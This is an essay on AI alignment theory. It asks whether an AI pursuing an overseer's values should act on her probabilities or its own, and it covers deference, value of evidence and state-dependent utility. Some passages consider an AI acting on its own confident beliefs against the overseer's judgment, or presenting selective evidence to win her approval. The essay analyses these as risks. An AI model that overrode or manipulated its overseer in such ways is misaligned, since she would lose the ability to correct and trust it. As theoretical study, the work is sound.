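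In practice, Shah was closer to Demski than the limiting case suggests. He generally favoured approaches like Demski's, because the right utility function would be hard to learn and errors could lead to catastrophe. *What is ambitious value learning?* similarly concedes that, without unlimited computing power and data, an AI learning someone's whole utility function might act on it before it has finished learning it, or apply it in new circumstances where it no longer holds. These are reasons to doubt that the AI has the overseer's values right, but they don't show that it should use her beliefs to pursue those values if it does.

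### What probabilities measure

Dai thought Demski had overlooked the more important question of what probabilities are. If they measure something objective, such as how real each possible world is, Dai would want the AI to use its greater intellect to find the correct ones. If they express how much a person cares about each possible world, perhaps the AI should learn them from her, as it does her other values. Dai was so unsure what his own probabilities should be that he doubted they contained anything he would want an AI to adopt uncritically.

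He had explored the question years earlier in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, which considers four answers:

- Only one possible world is real, and probabilities are beliefs about which one it is.
- All possible worlds are real, and probabilities are beliefs about which one you are in.
- Some worlds are more real than others, and probabilities measure how real each one is.
- All possible worlds are real, and probabilities measure how much you care about each.

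The last answer fits the way expected utility is calculated, though it may look strange. The calculation multiplies probabilities by utilities, so caring twice as much about a world has the same effect on a decision as thinking it twice as likely.

Dai found all four answers somewhat arbitrary. A prior is supposed to represent total ignorance, yet any particular prior contains some information. For example, a prior that favours worlds a short computer program can produce depends on someone's choice of programming language. Dai leaned towards the view that probabilities measure caring, because people are allowed to have arbitrary values.

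This choice of interpretation matters for the distant Omegas' bargain. The AI accepts the bargain and the overseer refuses it, because the AI's prior gives the Omegas' world far more weight than hers does. If probabilities measure how real worlds are and the AI has them right, she would be wrong to refuse. If they measure how much one cares about each world, the AI cares about the Omegas' world more than she does. The mixed rule then fails by its own standard, because the AI is partly pursuing values that aren't hers.

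One commenter thought the caring view made rationality pointless, because if nothing makes one prior correct, people might as well adopt one on which everything turns out as they wish. Dai answered that people can't choose what they care about in this way. He asked whether the commenter would start putting all their money into lottery tickets if given a conclusive argument that all possible worlds are real. If they wouldn't, they already care more about simple worlds than about worlds arranged for their benefit.

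Garrabrant also holds the caring view. In *Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs* he describes a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and says that he cares nine times as much about the futures in which it lands heads. He denies the apparent implication that people with different beliefs can never be wrong, and there is at least one good reason to agree with him. Even if the overseer's prior is entirely her own, she can miss evidence or make a mistake in working out what follows from it. An AI that has seen more evidence may have reached the probability that her prior would give if she had seen the same evidence. In that case its 90% for the plan doesn't reflect what the AI cares about, and using it respects her values even on the caring view.

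Dai's question therefore matters only for disagreements that would remain if the overseer and the AI had the same evidence and both reasoned from it correctly. These may be few in everyday matters. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, David Matolcsi argues that neither a formal prior nor betting odds can define probability for every question. If a friend put a 50% chance on Bigfoot standing in the next room, he would like to say the friend was wrong, but in some programming language a world with Bigfoot there has a very short description. He still finds probabilities useful for questions about rain or inflation, but gives them up for questions such as whether we live in a simulation. If he is right, the case for the mixed rule is strongest for ordinary plans, and "the AI's better beliefs" may have no definite meaning for questions about the Omegas.

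Demski replied to Dai that an overseer who is confused about probability should expect philosophical arguments to change her mind. Her prior already includes this expectation, so an AI that chooses its policy by her prior would plan to act differently if certain arguments came up, and might spend a lot of computing power looking for them. This lets the overseer-belief rule handle her confusion without anyone first settling what probabilities are. But it works only if the AI can use her prior to recognise good arguments when it finds them, and if she is as confused as Dai said he was, it may not be able to. Demski admitted it is unclear whether a person's prior contains anything worth locking in forever. He suspected there was more to say about how far her prior supports trusting other sets of beliefs.

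### Asking when the two diverge

The commenter who had predicted easy counterexamples to Demski's rule also proposed a compromise. If forced to choose a design immediately, the commenter would build an AI that uses the overseer's utilities and its own beliefs, but asks for clarification when its choice departs too far from what the overseer would approve.

The proposal needs some measure of "too far". One possibility is how much worse the AI's choice scores than the overseer's, judged by her own beliefs. In the plan example, trying scores −50 by her beliefs, which is 50 points worse than not trying. If she had said 66% and the AI 68%, they would still disagree about what to do, but trying would be only 2 points worse by her beliefs. A sensible threshold might make the AI ask in the first case and let it go ahead in the second. It would also let the AI buy the lottery ticket without explaining,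 since she could expect to lose at most $2.

When there is time to ask, the compromise handles the plan well. The AI gives its reasons for saying 90%. If they raise the overseer's estimate above two-thirds, she approves, and otherwise the AI leaves the plan alone. She gets the benefit of its knowledge whenever it can convince her. The AI has to estimate her beliefs as well as her values to know when to ask, and it has to accept her answer even if it thinks she is mistaken, which the mixed rule alone gives it no clear reason to do. (Assistance games, a formal model of an AI that learns a person's values while helping her, offer another reason for an AI to ask.)

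Conversation also lets the AI influence her. Shah raised this problem for Demski's rule, arguing that if an explanation can change what the overseer approves, the AI is aligned to something it can manipulate. The compromise has the same problem, because an AI that is confident in its plan has a reason to present whatever evidence will get her to agree.

The compromise needs a default for when there is no time to ask the overseer. In the sharper version of the plan, the AI gives success a 95% chance and the overseer gives it 5%. If the AI can't reach her, it must either go ahead, as the mixed rule would, or hold back, as the overseer-belief rule would. So the compromise doesn't resolve Demski's hardest case, though it makes such cases rarer.

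Holding back can also be risky. Suppose there is an emergency, and doing nothing has a value of −100. An overseer who gives the plan a 50% chance of working now prefers trying it, which she values at −50, so the AI can go ahead under either rule. An overseer who gives it a 5% chance still wants the AI to do nothing. She could set a default in advance for each kind of emergency, but she would first have to estimate how often an AI this confident is right.

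## The case for letting the overseer's beliefs decide when to trust the AI's

The main objection to the overseer-belief rule, which Shah raised in the comments on *Policy Alignment*, is that, like imitation, it seems to limit the AI to what people already know. That would be a serious defect, since people mostly want help with things they can't work out for themselves.

The objection is correct if the overseer scores one plan at a time using what she knows now. If she gives a plan a 50% chance of success, it scores −50, however long the AI has studied it. But a policy can have the AI act differently depending on what it finds. She can score such a policy without knowing what the AI will find, as long as she has an opinion about how accurate its findings will be. Patients rely on a similar opinion about their doctor when they take advice they couldn't have worked out themselves. On this third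 view, the AI should act on its own beliefs if and only if the overseer's beliefs imply that this is a good idea.

### Adding a check to the plan

Suppose the AI can check the plan before acting, and the result is either "good" or "bad". The overseer still gives the plan a 50% chance of working, with success worth +100 and failure −200. She thinks the result would be "good" 90% of the time if the plan would work and 20% of the time if it would fail. By her beliefs, there is a 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% chance that the plan would work and the result is "good", and a 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% chance that the plan would fail and the result is "good". A policy of trying the plan only after a "good" result therefore scores 0.45 × 100 − 0.10 × 200 = +25.

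If she thinks the check comes out "good" half the time whether or not the plan would work, the same policy scores 0.25 × 100 − 0.25 × 200 = −25.

| Policy | Score if she thinks the check is informative | Score if she thinks it is uninformative |
|---|---|---|
| Always try the plan | −50 | −50 |
| Never try it | 0 | 0 |
| Try it only after "good" | +25 | −25 |

The two columns have the same opinion of the plan and the same rule for the AI, and differ only in her opinion of the check. If she thinks the check is informative, she wants the AI to act on it, even if she couldn't run it herself and doesn't know what the result will be. A "good" result would raise her probability of success to 0.45 / 0.55, or about 82%, which is above the break-even point of two-thirds. A "bad" result would lower it to about 11%.

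With these payoffs and a 50% prior, the check is worth following if a "good" result is more than twice as likely for a plan that works as for one that fails. An overseer who is more sceptical of the plan needs a better check. If she gives the plan a 5% chance of working, "good" has to be more than 38 times as likely for a plan that works. A check that approves 90% of working plans would then have to approve fewer than 2.4% of failing ones.

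The AI's own confidence can serve as the check. If the overseer thinks the AI reports 90% for nine in ten of the plans that work and two in ten of those that fail, she should treat its 90% in the original example as a "good" result. Demski described the general case in a reply to a commenter. If the overseer trusts any algorithm's beliefs more than her own, or would do so under conditions that the AI can verify, the AI can pursue her values using that algorithm's probabilities, because she would prefer it to. If she trusts the AI itself in this way on every subject, an AI that follows her beliefs can use its own.

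### Trusting the AI with every decision

If the overseer trusted the AI enough, she would want it to use its own probabilities for everything. Philosophers have studied how much trust this takes when the expert is human. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) propose that you defer to an expert if, whatever decision you face, you would be at least as happy to settle it with the expert's probabilities as with your own. They compare this to giving someone power of attorney. Such decisions combine the expert's probabilities with your utilities, as the mixed rule does.

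They then work out what you have to believe about the expert for this to be so. Let X be any quantity the overseer is unsure about, such as the number of patients a drug will cure or the utility of a plan. Write E_H(X) for her expectation of X, and E_R(X) for the AI's expectation, which she may not know in advance. She totally trusts the AI if:

E_H(X | E_R(X) ≥ t) ≥ t, for every quantity X and every number t

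In words, if she learned only that the AI expects X to be at least t, she would also expect X to be at least t. The same holds for "at most", because X can be any quantity, including the negative of another one.

Dorst and colleagues prove that, when the number of possible worlds is finite, you totally trust an expert exactly when you would let the expert make any decision for you. Suppose total trust fails because the overseer would expect a plan to be worth only 6 on learning that the AI expects at least 10. Now let the choice be between the plan and a sure amount just below 10. The AI will take the plan whenever it expects 10 or more, and in those cases she expects to get 6 when she could have had almost 10. She would do better to take the sure amount herself. The harder half of the proof shows that whenever there is a decision she would rather keep, total trust fails for some quantity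 X and threshold t.

Total trust is also equivalent to expecting the AI's estimates to be at least as accurate as yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy. A measure is reasonable, in their sense, if anyone with coherent probabilities expects their own estimate to do better on it than any other particular number. One measure isn't enough, as they show with an example in which you expect the expert to have smaller squared errors than you on every quantity, but still shouldn't let the expert make every decision.

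An overseer can want the AI to act on its check without trusting it totally. Suppose a "good" result would leave the AI 90% sure of the plan and her 82% sure. Learning that the AI is at least 90% sure would not make her 90% sure, so the condition for total trust fails. This does no harm in the example, because both figures are above the break-even point of two-thirds. But if failure lost 600 instead of 200, the break-even point would be about 86%, between their two figures. The AI would go ahead after a "good" result, and she would value letting it decide at 45 − 60 = −15.

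Trusting the AI on each factual question separately is also not enough. Dorst and colleagues describe a case with three possibilities, which you think have probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27%. Whenever you learn that an expert's confidence in a proposition is at least some level, yours becomes at least that high too. You are then offered a bet that pays 29 in the first case and loses 3 in the second and 13 in the third. You expect to lose 0.26 on it, but you are certain the expert would accept, because the bet has an expected value of at least 0.3 under every set of probabilities you think the expert might hold. An overseer might therefore find that an AI deserves her trust on each yes-or-no question, and still have reason not to let it choose between plans with several possible results.

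Total trust also rules out disagreements whose direction the overseer can foresee, because her probabilities have to be an average of the ones she thinks the AI might have. She can't, for example, totally trust an AI that she is sure will be more optimistic than she is. In Demski's hardest case, the AI gives the plan a 95% chance and she gives it 5%. If she still gives it 5% after taking the AI's confidence into account, she doesn't trust the AI about this plan, and an AI that follows her beliefs won't carry it out. If 5% was her estimate beforehand, the AI's confidence might change her mind.

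### Trust without agreement

An older account of deference is stricter. According to a principle called Reflection, if you learn that the expert's probability for rain is exactly 70%, yours should become 70% too. You can't fully follow this principle if the expert is modest, meaning unsure whether their own opinions are the ones that deserve deference. If you learn that the expert holds a certain set of opinions, you become certain that those are the expert's opinions. A modest expert who holds them isn't certain of this, so your probability can't match the expert's on that point.

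Total trust allows for modesty. Suppose you consider two possibilities equally likely. If the first is true, the expert gives it 90%, and if the second is true, the expert gives it 80%. Either way, the expert is closer to the truth than you are, so you have good reason to let the expert decide. But if you learned that the expert gives the first possibility 90%, you would become certain of it, because the expert gives it 90% only when it is true.

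Total trust still rules out deferring to some experts. If an expert always gave 80% to whichever possibility was false, you would expect to lose every even bet the expert made for you, so total trust doesn't permit deference to that expert. A popular amendment to Reflection, on which you adopt the opinions the expert would have after learning who the expert is, does permit it.

Most experts deserve trust only on some subjects. Dorst and colleagues would let a weather forecaster decide what to do about tomorrow's weather, but not whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. To limit total trust to one question, we apply the condition only to quantities that its answer determines. If we narrow it further to a single quantity, we must state the "at least" and "at most" versions separately, since neither implies the other.

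*Local Trust*, a blog post based on the paper, gives an example. Alice forecasts whether it will rain tomorrow, and you have the following beliefs about her forecasts.

| Alice's forecast | Chance that she gives it | Your chance of rain if she does |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 | 100% |
| 75% | 1/3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1/5 | 0% |

Before hearing from her, you think there is a 40% chance of rain. If you learned only that her forecast was at least 75%, your probability would rise to 75%. Your probability would also meet any other threshold that you learned her forecast had met, so you totally trust her about rain. But if you learned that her forecast was exactly 75%, your probability would be 70%.

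The gap matters for some bets. Suppose you win $28 if it rains and lose $72 if it doesn't. The bet is worth taking if the chance of rain is above 72%.

- If you decide alone, you refuse the bet and get $0.
- If Alice decides for you, she accepts when her forecast is 75% or 100%. By your beliefs, there is a 30% chance that she accepts and it rains and a 10% chance that she accepts and it stays dry, so this is worth 0.3 × $28 − 0.1 × $72 = $1.20.
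- If you hear her forecast and then decide, you accept only when it is 100%, which is worth $28 / 15, or about $1.87.

Here Alice stands for the AI and you stand for the overseer. Letting Alice decide corresponds to the mixed rule. Hearing her forecast and then deciding yourself corresponds to the overseer-belief rule, applied to policies that take the AI's probabilities as an input. By the overseer's beliefs, the overseer-belief rule never does worse than the mixed rule, because one of the policies it can choose is to act on the AI's probabilities as given. Total trust guarantees only that the mixed rule does at least as well as the overseer deciding alone. So even an overseer who totally trusts her AI may have something to add, such as knowing that the AI is slightly overconfident when it gives a probability of 75%.

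One reader of the post observed that "you" seem to know more than Alice does about her own calibration. According to the reply, this is right, because Alice is an expert on rain but not necessarily on the quality of her own beliefs. The reply also said that the conditions concern only how you would react to her forecasts and don't require the forecasts to be calibrated. So an overseer's trust can be mistaken even if it meets every condition.

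The theory of trust on a single question is less complete than the general theory. Dorst and colleagues prove that the link with accuracy holds for a single quantity. They conjecture that trusting an expert on a question is also equivalent to being willing to let the expert make every decision that depends on it, but they prove only that this willingness implies trust.

### Free evidence

Hearing Alice's forecast could not have made you expect to do worse. This is an instance of a general result, of which the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof in 1967. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why we should prefer probabilities based on more evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

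Good's theorem is that someone who can make a free observation before choosing expects at least as much utility from observing first as from choosing now, and more if some possible result would change their choice. The check on the plan illustrates the proof. By the overseer's beliefs, trying the plan contributes 45 − 20 = +25 in the cases where the check comes out "good" and 5 − 80 = −75 in the cases where it comes out "bad". Not trying contributes 0 in both.

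If she chooses now, she has to pick one act for both sets of cases. Trying totals 25 − 75 = −50, so she picks not trying and gets 0. If she waits, she can pick the better act for each result, which gives 25 + 0 = 25. Picking separately can never do worse than making one pick for all results, since she can still pick the same act every time.

Good's theorem implies that she loses nothing by letting the AI gather free evidence, as long as her own beliefs determine how it responds. This is consistent with the −25 for acting on an uninformative check, because she can instead ignore the check and score 0. The theorem doesn't justify letting the AI's probabilities determine the response unless she also believes that the AI deserves her trust. She trusts her own later self in this way if she expects to learn in the normal way, because her later probabilities will be her present ones adjusted for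 new evidence, but she has no such guarantee about an AI that started with different probabilities.

Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge* that the proof assumes the observation is free and that making it changes nothing else that matters. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry, and he uses it up by lighting it to check. An AI could make the same mistake if it tested a plan by carrying out part of it.

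The person must also be certain that they will learn correctly from the evidence and then choose the best act. Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows, and a compulsive loser who learns correctly but then picks the worst option. An overseer who expects her AI to misread its tests is in a position like the prisoner's, and has reason to prefer an AI that runs fewer of them.

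The theorem also fails for agents that treat their own acts as evidence. In a version of Newcomb's problem, the experimenter offers to let you look inside the closed box before choosing, and the predictions are just as accurate for people who accept. Someone who follows evidential decision theory knows that they will take both boxes after looking, whatever they see, and that taking both is a sign that the closed box is empty. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, they will refuse to look, because they expect 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000 if they look and $900,000 if they take only the closed box without looking.

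Demski's case of the predictor's box involves a similar problem. The AI's knowledge of Omega's program isn't free evidence, because having it affects how much Omega puts in the box. The lottery numbers in Shah's example are free evidence, so the theorem applies to them. The overseer may therefore want her AI to use everything it knows about lotteries, while she remains wary of what it learns about predictors.

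### Does starting from her prior lose anything?

In 2020, Demski argued that designers lose nothing by giving an AI the overseer's prior along with her utility function. Suppose the AI has access to a machine-learned model. If the overseer trusts that model, an AI that starts from her prior will also trust it and use it. If she doesn't, she has no reason to want the AI to use it.

His follow-up post *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) describes how such trust could arise. Imagine a practising psychiatrist who has studied philosophy, holds a doctorate in psychology, and has won a Nobel prize for a theory of depression that led to better drugs and therapies. You might trust her more than yourself to judge how depressed someone is, even though you couldn't have come up with the theory. Similarly, the overseer can watch what the AI does, look at how its designers built it,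 and become confident that its estimates are better than hers.

Demski's argument shows that the overseer loses nothing by her own judgment, but she may in fact lose a great deal if she wrongly distrusts the AI. This would happen if Shah's AI knew the winning lottery numbers and she thought it was deluded. Supporters of the mixed rule can say that they want to avoid this kind of loss, but they then need a reason to think that the AI deserves more trust than she gives it. If they can offer her that reason, she can take it into account herself.

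The commenter's objection about the lottery numbers still needs an answer. If the AI may score "tell her the right answer" instead of the particular words it will say, nothing seems to stop it from scoring "do the right thing".

One option is to have the overseer score only policies that map the AI's observations to acts. Suppose a question has 1,000 possible answers, all equally likely to the overseer, and she thinks a certain program gets such questions right 95% of the time. She gives "answer 417" a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, and "give whatever answer the program produces" a 95% chance. The AI can follow the second instruction because it can see what the program produces. It can't follow "do the right thing", because nothing it observes is labelled as the right thing. The list of policies therefore includes giving the program's answer but not "do the right thing". It also includes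 following the advice of programs the overseer has never heard of, and she will need some opinion about those programs before she can score these policies.

### Outperforming someone whose prior the AI shares

In a review of *The Pointers Problem*, the 2020 post by John Wentworth that Demski was following up, AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy agreed with Demski that the AI should use the overseer's prior as well as her utility function, since running the AI ought to be rational from the overseer's point of view. But to learn the overseer's prior and utility function from her behaviour, the AI has to assume that she acts nearly as well as anyone with that prior could. If she does, it is puzzling how an AI with the same prior could outperform her.

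Kosoy answers that the AI can observe and do things the overseer can't. Even with the same prior, the two can reach different conclusions, just as two people who agree on what each possible test result would show will still disagree about a patient if only one of them has seen the results. An AI with more sensors and more ways to act can do better than the overseer while accepting everything she believes about how evidence bears on the world.

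This may seem unsatisfying, because we expect an advanced AI to be smarter than its overseer, not just better equipped. Kosoy replies that being smarter can be treated as a special case of being better equipped. In a framework Kosoy calls Turing RL, the AI's extra equipment includes a computer it can program. The output of a program counts as an observation, and access to the computer in effect gives the AI a richer set of hypotheses than the overseer has.

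Suppose the overseer considers the 10,000th digit of pi equally likely to be odd or even. An even-money bet of $1 on either is then worth nothing to her. But she is confident that a computer running a well-known program will print the correct digit. By her prior, a policy of running the program and betting on the result is worth almost $1, so an AI with her prior will follow this policy and win, even though she had no opinion about the digit. Such an AI would still pay Omega in the counterfactual mugging, because Omega's offer, unlike the payoff of an ordinary bet, depends on what the AI would do if the digit were odd.

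The puzzle is also less severe for real people than for Kosoy's nearly optimal overseer. Someone with all the relevant evidence may still overlook the best plan, and an AI can find it by searching longer, as Demski suggested. But the more mistakes an overseer makes, the harder it is to learn her prior from her actions.

Kosoy thought that Wentworth's post had overlooked that people learn. Any fixed picture of the world the overseer has is best seen as a prior that experience can revise. Kosoy's proposal also maps each of the AI's hypotheses to the concepts the overseer's values refer to. It leaves some questions open, such as how much an agent can be guaranteed to learn when two hypotheses predict exactly the same observations but differ in what she cares about.

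### What she rules out and whom she trusts

The overseer's beliefs still limit how far she can trust the AI when she gives a possibility zero probability. Evidence multiplies the odds she gives to a hypothesis, so one that starts at one in a million can become likely if it predicts the evidence well enough, but no evidence can raise one that starts at zero. The proofs in *Deference Done Better* imply that an expert whom she totally trusts must also give zero probability to anything she has ruled out. If the AI instead gave such a possibility 1%, it would accept a bet that pays 1,000 if the possibility is real and loses 1 otherwise, since it would expect to gain about 9. The overseer would want to make that decision herself, because she would be certain of losing 1.

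People rarely rule possibilities out on purpose; more often, they have never thought of them. Wentworth notes that genetic engineering might not fit into a premodern thinker's world model at all. A premodern overseer could still do well if she kept some probability for causes she hadn't imagined and thought her AI was good at finding them. She could then approve planting whatever seed the AI recommended and judge it by the harvest. She would find it much harder to judge a plan whose main risks involved something she had no concept of, because she wouldn't know what warning signs to look for.

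The other limits come from trust that she gives or withholds by mistake. In the plan example, if she thinks the check is informative when it is no better than a coin toss, the AI will act on it and she will lose 25 per plan on average. If she makes the opposite mistake, the AI will leave every plan alone and she will miss out on 25 per plan. She will lose even more, 80 per plan, if she trusts a check that comes out "good" for 20% of the plans that work and 90% of those that fail.

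She can reduce the risk of both mistakes by having the AI run its check on old plans whose results she knows. Suppose she thinks the check is equally likely to be informative or a coin toss, so acting on it has an expected score of (25 − 25) / 2 = 0. If the AI checks five plans that worked and five that failed, and gets all ten right, the odds that the check is informative rise from even to about 198 to 1. This calculation assumes that the check works as well on new plans as on old ones. An AI that had read how the old plans turned out could get all ten right without being able to judge a new plan.

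## Whether an overseer's values can be separated from her beliefs

An AI that follows the mixed rule has to know the overseer's utility function separately from her beliefs. If the AI learns about her by watching her choices, it may never be able to separate the two, because caring very little about a possibility and thinking it very unlikely can lead to the same choices.

Two hypothetical overseers, Ann and Beth, both refuse the plan from the earlier examples. Ann has the beliefs and values used so far. Beth is more optimistic about the plan, but she gains less from success and minds failure more.

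| | Ann | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Her probability of success | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Value of success | +100 | +75 |
| Value of failure | −200 | −300 |
| Score for trying, by her beliefs | −50 | −50 |
| Score for trying, by an AI's 75% | +25 | −18.75 |

For both Ann and Beth, the possibility of success adds 50 to the score and the possibility of failure subtracts 100. An AI that sees enough of their choices can work out these two contributions, but not how each divides into a probability and a value. Suppose Beth also values everything else three-quarters as much as Ann does if the plan would work, and one and a half times as much if it would fail. The two then always make the same choice.

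An AI that is 75% sure of the plan and follows the mixed rule should carry it out for Ann but not for Beth. If it can't tell which of them it works for, it doesn't know what the mixed rule requires. Under the overseer-belief rule, it wouldn't carry out the plan for either of them.

Ann and Beth are only two of the possibilities. An overseer who gives success any probability q between 0 and 1 would make the same choices if she valued success at 50/q and failure at −100/(1 − q). With the AI's 75% probability of success, the mixed rule favours the plan whenever q is below 60%. With the 90% from the original example, it favours the plan whenever q is below about 82%, so a rough idea of the overseer's beliefs is sometimes enough to determine whether the rule favours the plan.

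The post *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* describes a larger gap. April thinks that AI alignment research is 10% likely to work and that success would be as good as saving 10 billion lives. Autumn gives it a 0.001% chance but thinks success would be as good as saving 100 trillion. Both value the research at 1 billion lives, so they fund the same things. An AI that gave the research a 1% chance would value it at 100 million lives on April's behalf and 1 trillion on Autumn's.

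Demski raised the problem in *Policy Alignment* with the example of an agent that cares only about love and can't assign any value to a universe where love isn't real. The agent seems to ignore evidence that love isn't real. We can explain this by saying that it doesn't care what happens in such a universe, or that it is almost certain it doesn't live in one. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sometimes use the word "probutility" for the combination of probability and utility that we can infer from an agent's choices. Demski concluded that a person's utility function may not make sense apart from her probabilities.

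### State-dependent utility

Decision theorists had met this problem long before, in Leonard Savage's theory of choice. Savage wanted to infer a person's beliefs from the bets she prefers. If her preferences among all possible bets satisfy his axioms, exactly one probability function fits them, provided that each prize is worth the same to her whatever happens. The game theorist Robert Aumann challenged this condition in a 1971 letter, published as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). Economists call utility state-dependent when the worth of a prize depends on what happens.

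The economist Mononen, who credits Aumann with the point, gives the example of health insurance. Suppose someone pays $200 for insurance that pays out $1,000 if she falls ill. If a dollar is always worth the same to her, she must think she has at least a 20% chance of falling ill. If a dollar is worth twice as much to her when she is ill, a chance of one in nine is enough. An observer who wrongly assumes that a dollar is always worth the same to her will overestimate how likely she thinks she is to fall ill.

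Looking at more of a person's bets does not reveal whether her values are state-dependent. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, explains why, using an example from a 1990 paper by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane. Suppose a euro will be worth one dollar if the government wins an election and two dollars if it loses. A voter values money in proportion to its amount, and is indifferent between getting $100 if the government wins and $100 if it loses. If a dollar is worth the same to her whether the government wins or loses, she considers the two results equally likely. But at these exchange rates she must also be indifferent between €100 if the government wins and €50 if it loses. If the euro is what has constant worth to her, she thinks the government is twice as likely to lose as to win. Her bets satisfy Savage's axioms in both currencies, so they cannot show which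 currency has constant worth to her.

In general, let P(s) be the probability that fits her choices if we assume constant values, and u(x) the value of prize x. Now pick any other probabilities Q(s), as long as they are above zero wherever P(s) is, and let the value of the prize depend on the state:

uₛ(x) = u(x) · P(s) / Q(s)

Then Q(s) · uₛ(x) = P(s) · u(x), so every bet gets the same score as before. This is how Beth's values come from Ann's. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* concludes that we cannot test whether Savage's probabilities are the person's actual beliefs, even if she has precise beliefs and her choices fit the theory perfectly.

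### Jeffrey and Bolker's result

Savage's theory asks for preferences among some strange bets. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, gives the example of a bet on which tomorrow's weather will be fine if a coin lands heads, though no coin can affect the weather. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* avoids such bets by having a person rank propositions by how pleased she would be to learn they are true. The utility of a proposition is how good she expects things to be if it is true, so it always depends on her beliefs as well as her wants.

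The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved how far such a ranking determines her probabilities and utilities. His theorem assumes that she can compare any two propositions, that her preferences satisfy certain consistency conditions, and that every proposition can be divided into more specific ones. If P and U represent her ranking, then so do P′ and U′ exactly when there are numbers a, b, c and d such that, for every proposition A:

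P′(A) = P(A) · (c · U(A) + d)

U′(A) = (a · U(A) + b) / (c · U(A) + d)

The numbers have to meet three conditions:

- ad − bc > 0, which keeps the ranking from being reversed.
- c · U(T) + d = 1, where T is a proposition that is certain to be true. This makes the new probabilities add up to 1.
- c · U(A) + d > 0 for every A that she ranks, which keeps the new probabilities positive.

If c is zero, her probabilities stay the same and only the scale of her utilities changes, as in ordinary expected utility theory. If c is not zero, her probabilities change too, and some of what looked like value is now represented as probability, or the reverse.

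For Ann, let b = 0, d = 500c and a = 450c, with c chosen to meet the second condition. Her utilities become U′ = 450U / (U + 500). Success is now worth +75 and failure −300, as for Beth, while trying the plan still scores −50 and not trying still scores 0. If the plan is tried, the probabilities of success and failure are multiplied by factors proportional to 100 + 500 = 600 and −200 + 500 = 300 respectively, so even odds of success become two to one.

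If the plan isn't tried, though, both possibilities are worth 0, so the odds that it would have worked stay even. Under the new description, trying the plan is therefore evidence that it works. Demski's post *Probability is real and value is complex* has a similar example, in which the transformation makes taking the left of two paths evidence about where the paths lead. He agreed with a commenter that this correlation is weird, but thought that axioms that exclude it, such as Savage's, are "cheating". He calls the transformation the Jeffrey-Bolker rotation and notes that Nesov found something similar in 2009.

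The transformation preserves the ranking of every proposition, including those that say "the AI follows policy π". The overseer-belief rule therefore gives the same answer under every description that the theorem allows, which Demski counts as an advantage. But this invariance holds only on the evidential reading of his formula. Suppose an overseer with Ann's values gives the plan a 68% chance of working, so that trying scores +4, and thinks the AI is equally likely to try or not. After the same transformation, her overall probability that the plan would work is about 74.5%. A causal reasoner who used this probability with the new values would score trying at about −21. An AI that uses the causal reading therefore can't treat all these descriptions as interchangeable.

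The third condition also limits how much the transformation can change. If Ann ranks some prospects as low as −10,000 and others as high as +10,000, c must be small enough to keep her probability of success, given that the plan is tried, between 49% and 51%. Broome notes that if her utilities have no upper or lower limit, c must be zero and her probabilities are fixed. So if an overseer also cares about much larger matters, there may be little room for this kind of ambiguity about an everyday plan. State-dependent utility has no such limit, because it assumes that the AI sees only choices between acts, not how pleased she would be by every possible piece of news.

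### Whether new evidence separates them

Shah thought there must be a real difference between probabilities and utilities. In his exchange with Demski, he suggested that probabilities change in response to new information, while an ideal agent's utilities don't. If so, an AI could observe which part of the overseer's probutilities changes as she receives new evidence.

We can test this with the check described earlier, which comes out "good" for 90% of plans that would work and 20% of plans that would fail. Ann and Beth both accept these figures and update correctly.

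| | Ann | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success after "good" | 82% | 90% |
| Score for trying after "good" | +45.5 | +37.5 |
| Probability of success after "bad" | 11% | 20% |
| Score for trying after "bad" | −167 | −225 |

As Shah said, Ann's and Beth's probabilities have changed but their values haven't. But both would still try the plan after "good" and leave it alone after "bad". Before the check, both also value the policy of trying only after "good" at +25. An AI that follows the overseer-belief rule can therefore use the check without knowing which of them it serves.

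The equivalence still holds because updating divides every score by the probability of the evidence. After "good", Ann's score is 25 / 0.55 and Beth's is 25 / 0.667. Each of them divides all her scores by a single positive number, so the order of her options can't change.

Ann does expect a "good" result less often than Beth, 55% of the time compared with 67%. If the AI watches one of them run the check on many similar plans and she goes ahead with 55% of them, this suggests that she has Ann's beliefs.

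The economist Jay Lu has turned this kind of observation into a general method. UC Irvine's announcement of a talk by Lu, *Bayesian Theory of State Dependent Utilities* (2016), describes a model that assumes, as Shah does, that information affects beliefs but not tastes. An observer who knows someone's preferences before she gets information, and how often she makes each choice afterwards, can recover her prior and her state-dependent utilities. *Bayesian Identification* (Lu 2019) shows that choice frequencies alone are enough if the observer can compare two sources of information, one strictly more informative than the other. One source is enough if the observer already knows how the information relates to the facts.

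So Shah's difference can separate beliefs from values, but only when combined with frequencies. The inference in the example also assumes that results occur as often as the overseer expects. If Beth is too optimistic and only 55% of her plans pass the check, the AI will mistake her for Ann. It will then carry out a plan at 75% that it should have rejected according to Beth's values.

### What else could reveal her values

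The simplest remedy is to ask the overseer how likely she thinks the plan is to work. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* provides a formal version. Under certain conditions, only one probability function fits both a person's preferences and her judgments about which of two things she is more confident in. If Ann is as confident that the plan will work as that a fair coin will land heads, her probability is 1/2, and the AI can work out that success is worth +100 to her.

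Many economists would not accept this, because they want to infer beliefs from choices alone, and Baccelli sets verbal reports aside for that reason. An AI doesn't have to follow this restriction, but it does need some reason to think that the number the overseer states is the one that guides her choices. A calibration record helps. If half of the plans she called 50% likely to work have worked, her figure at least reflects something real, though she might still act on a gut feeling that differs from it.

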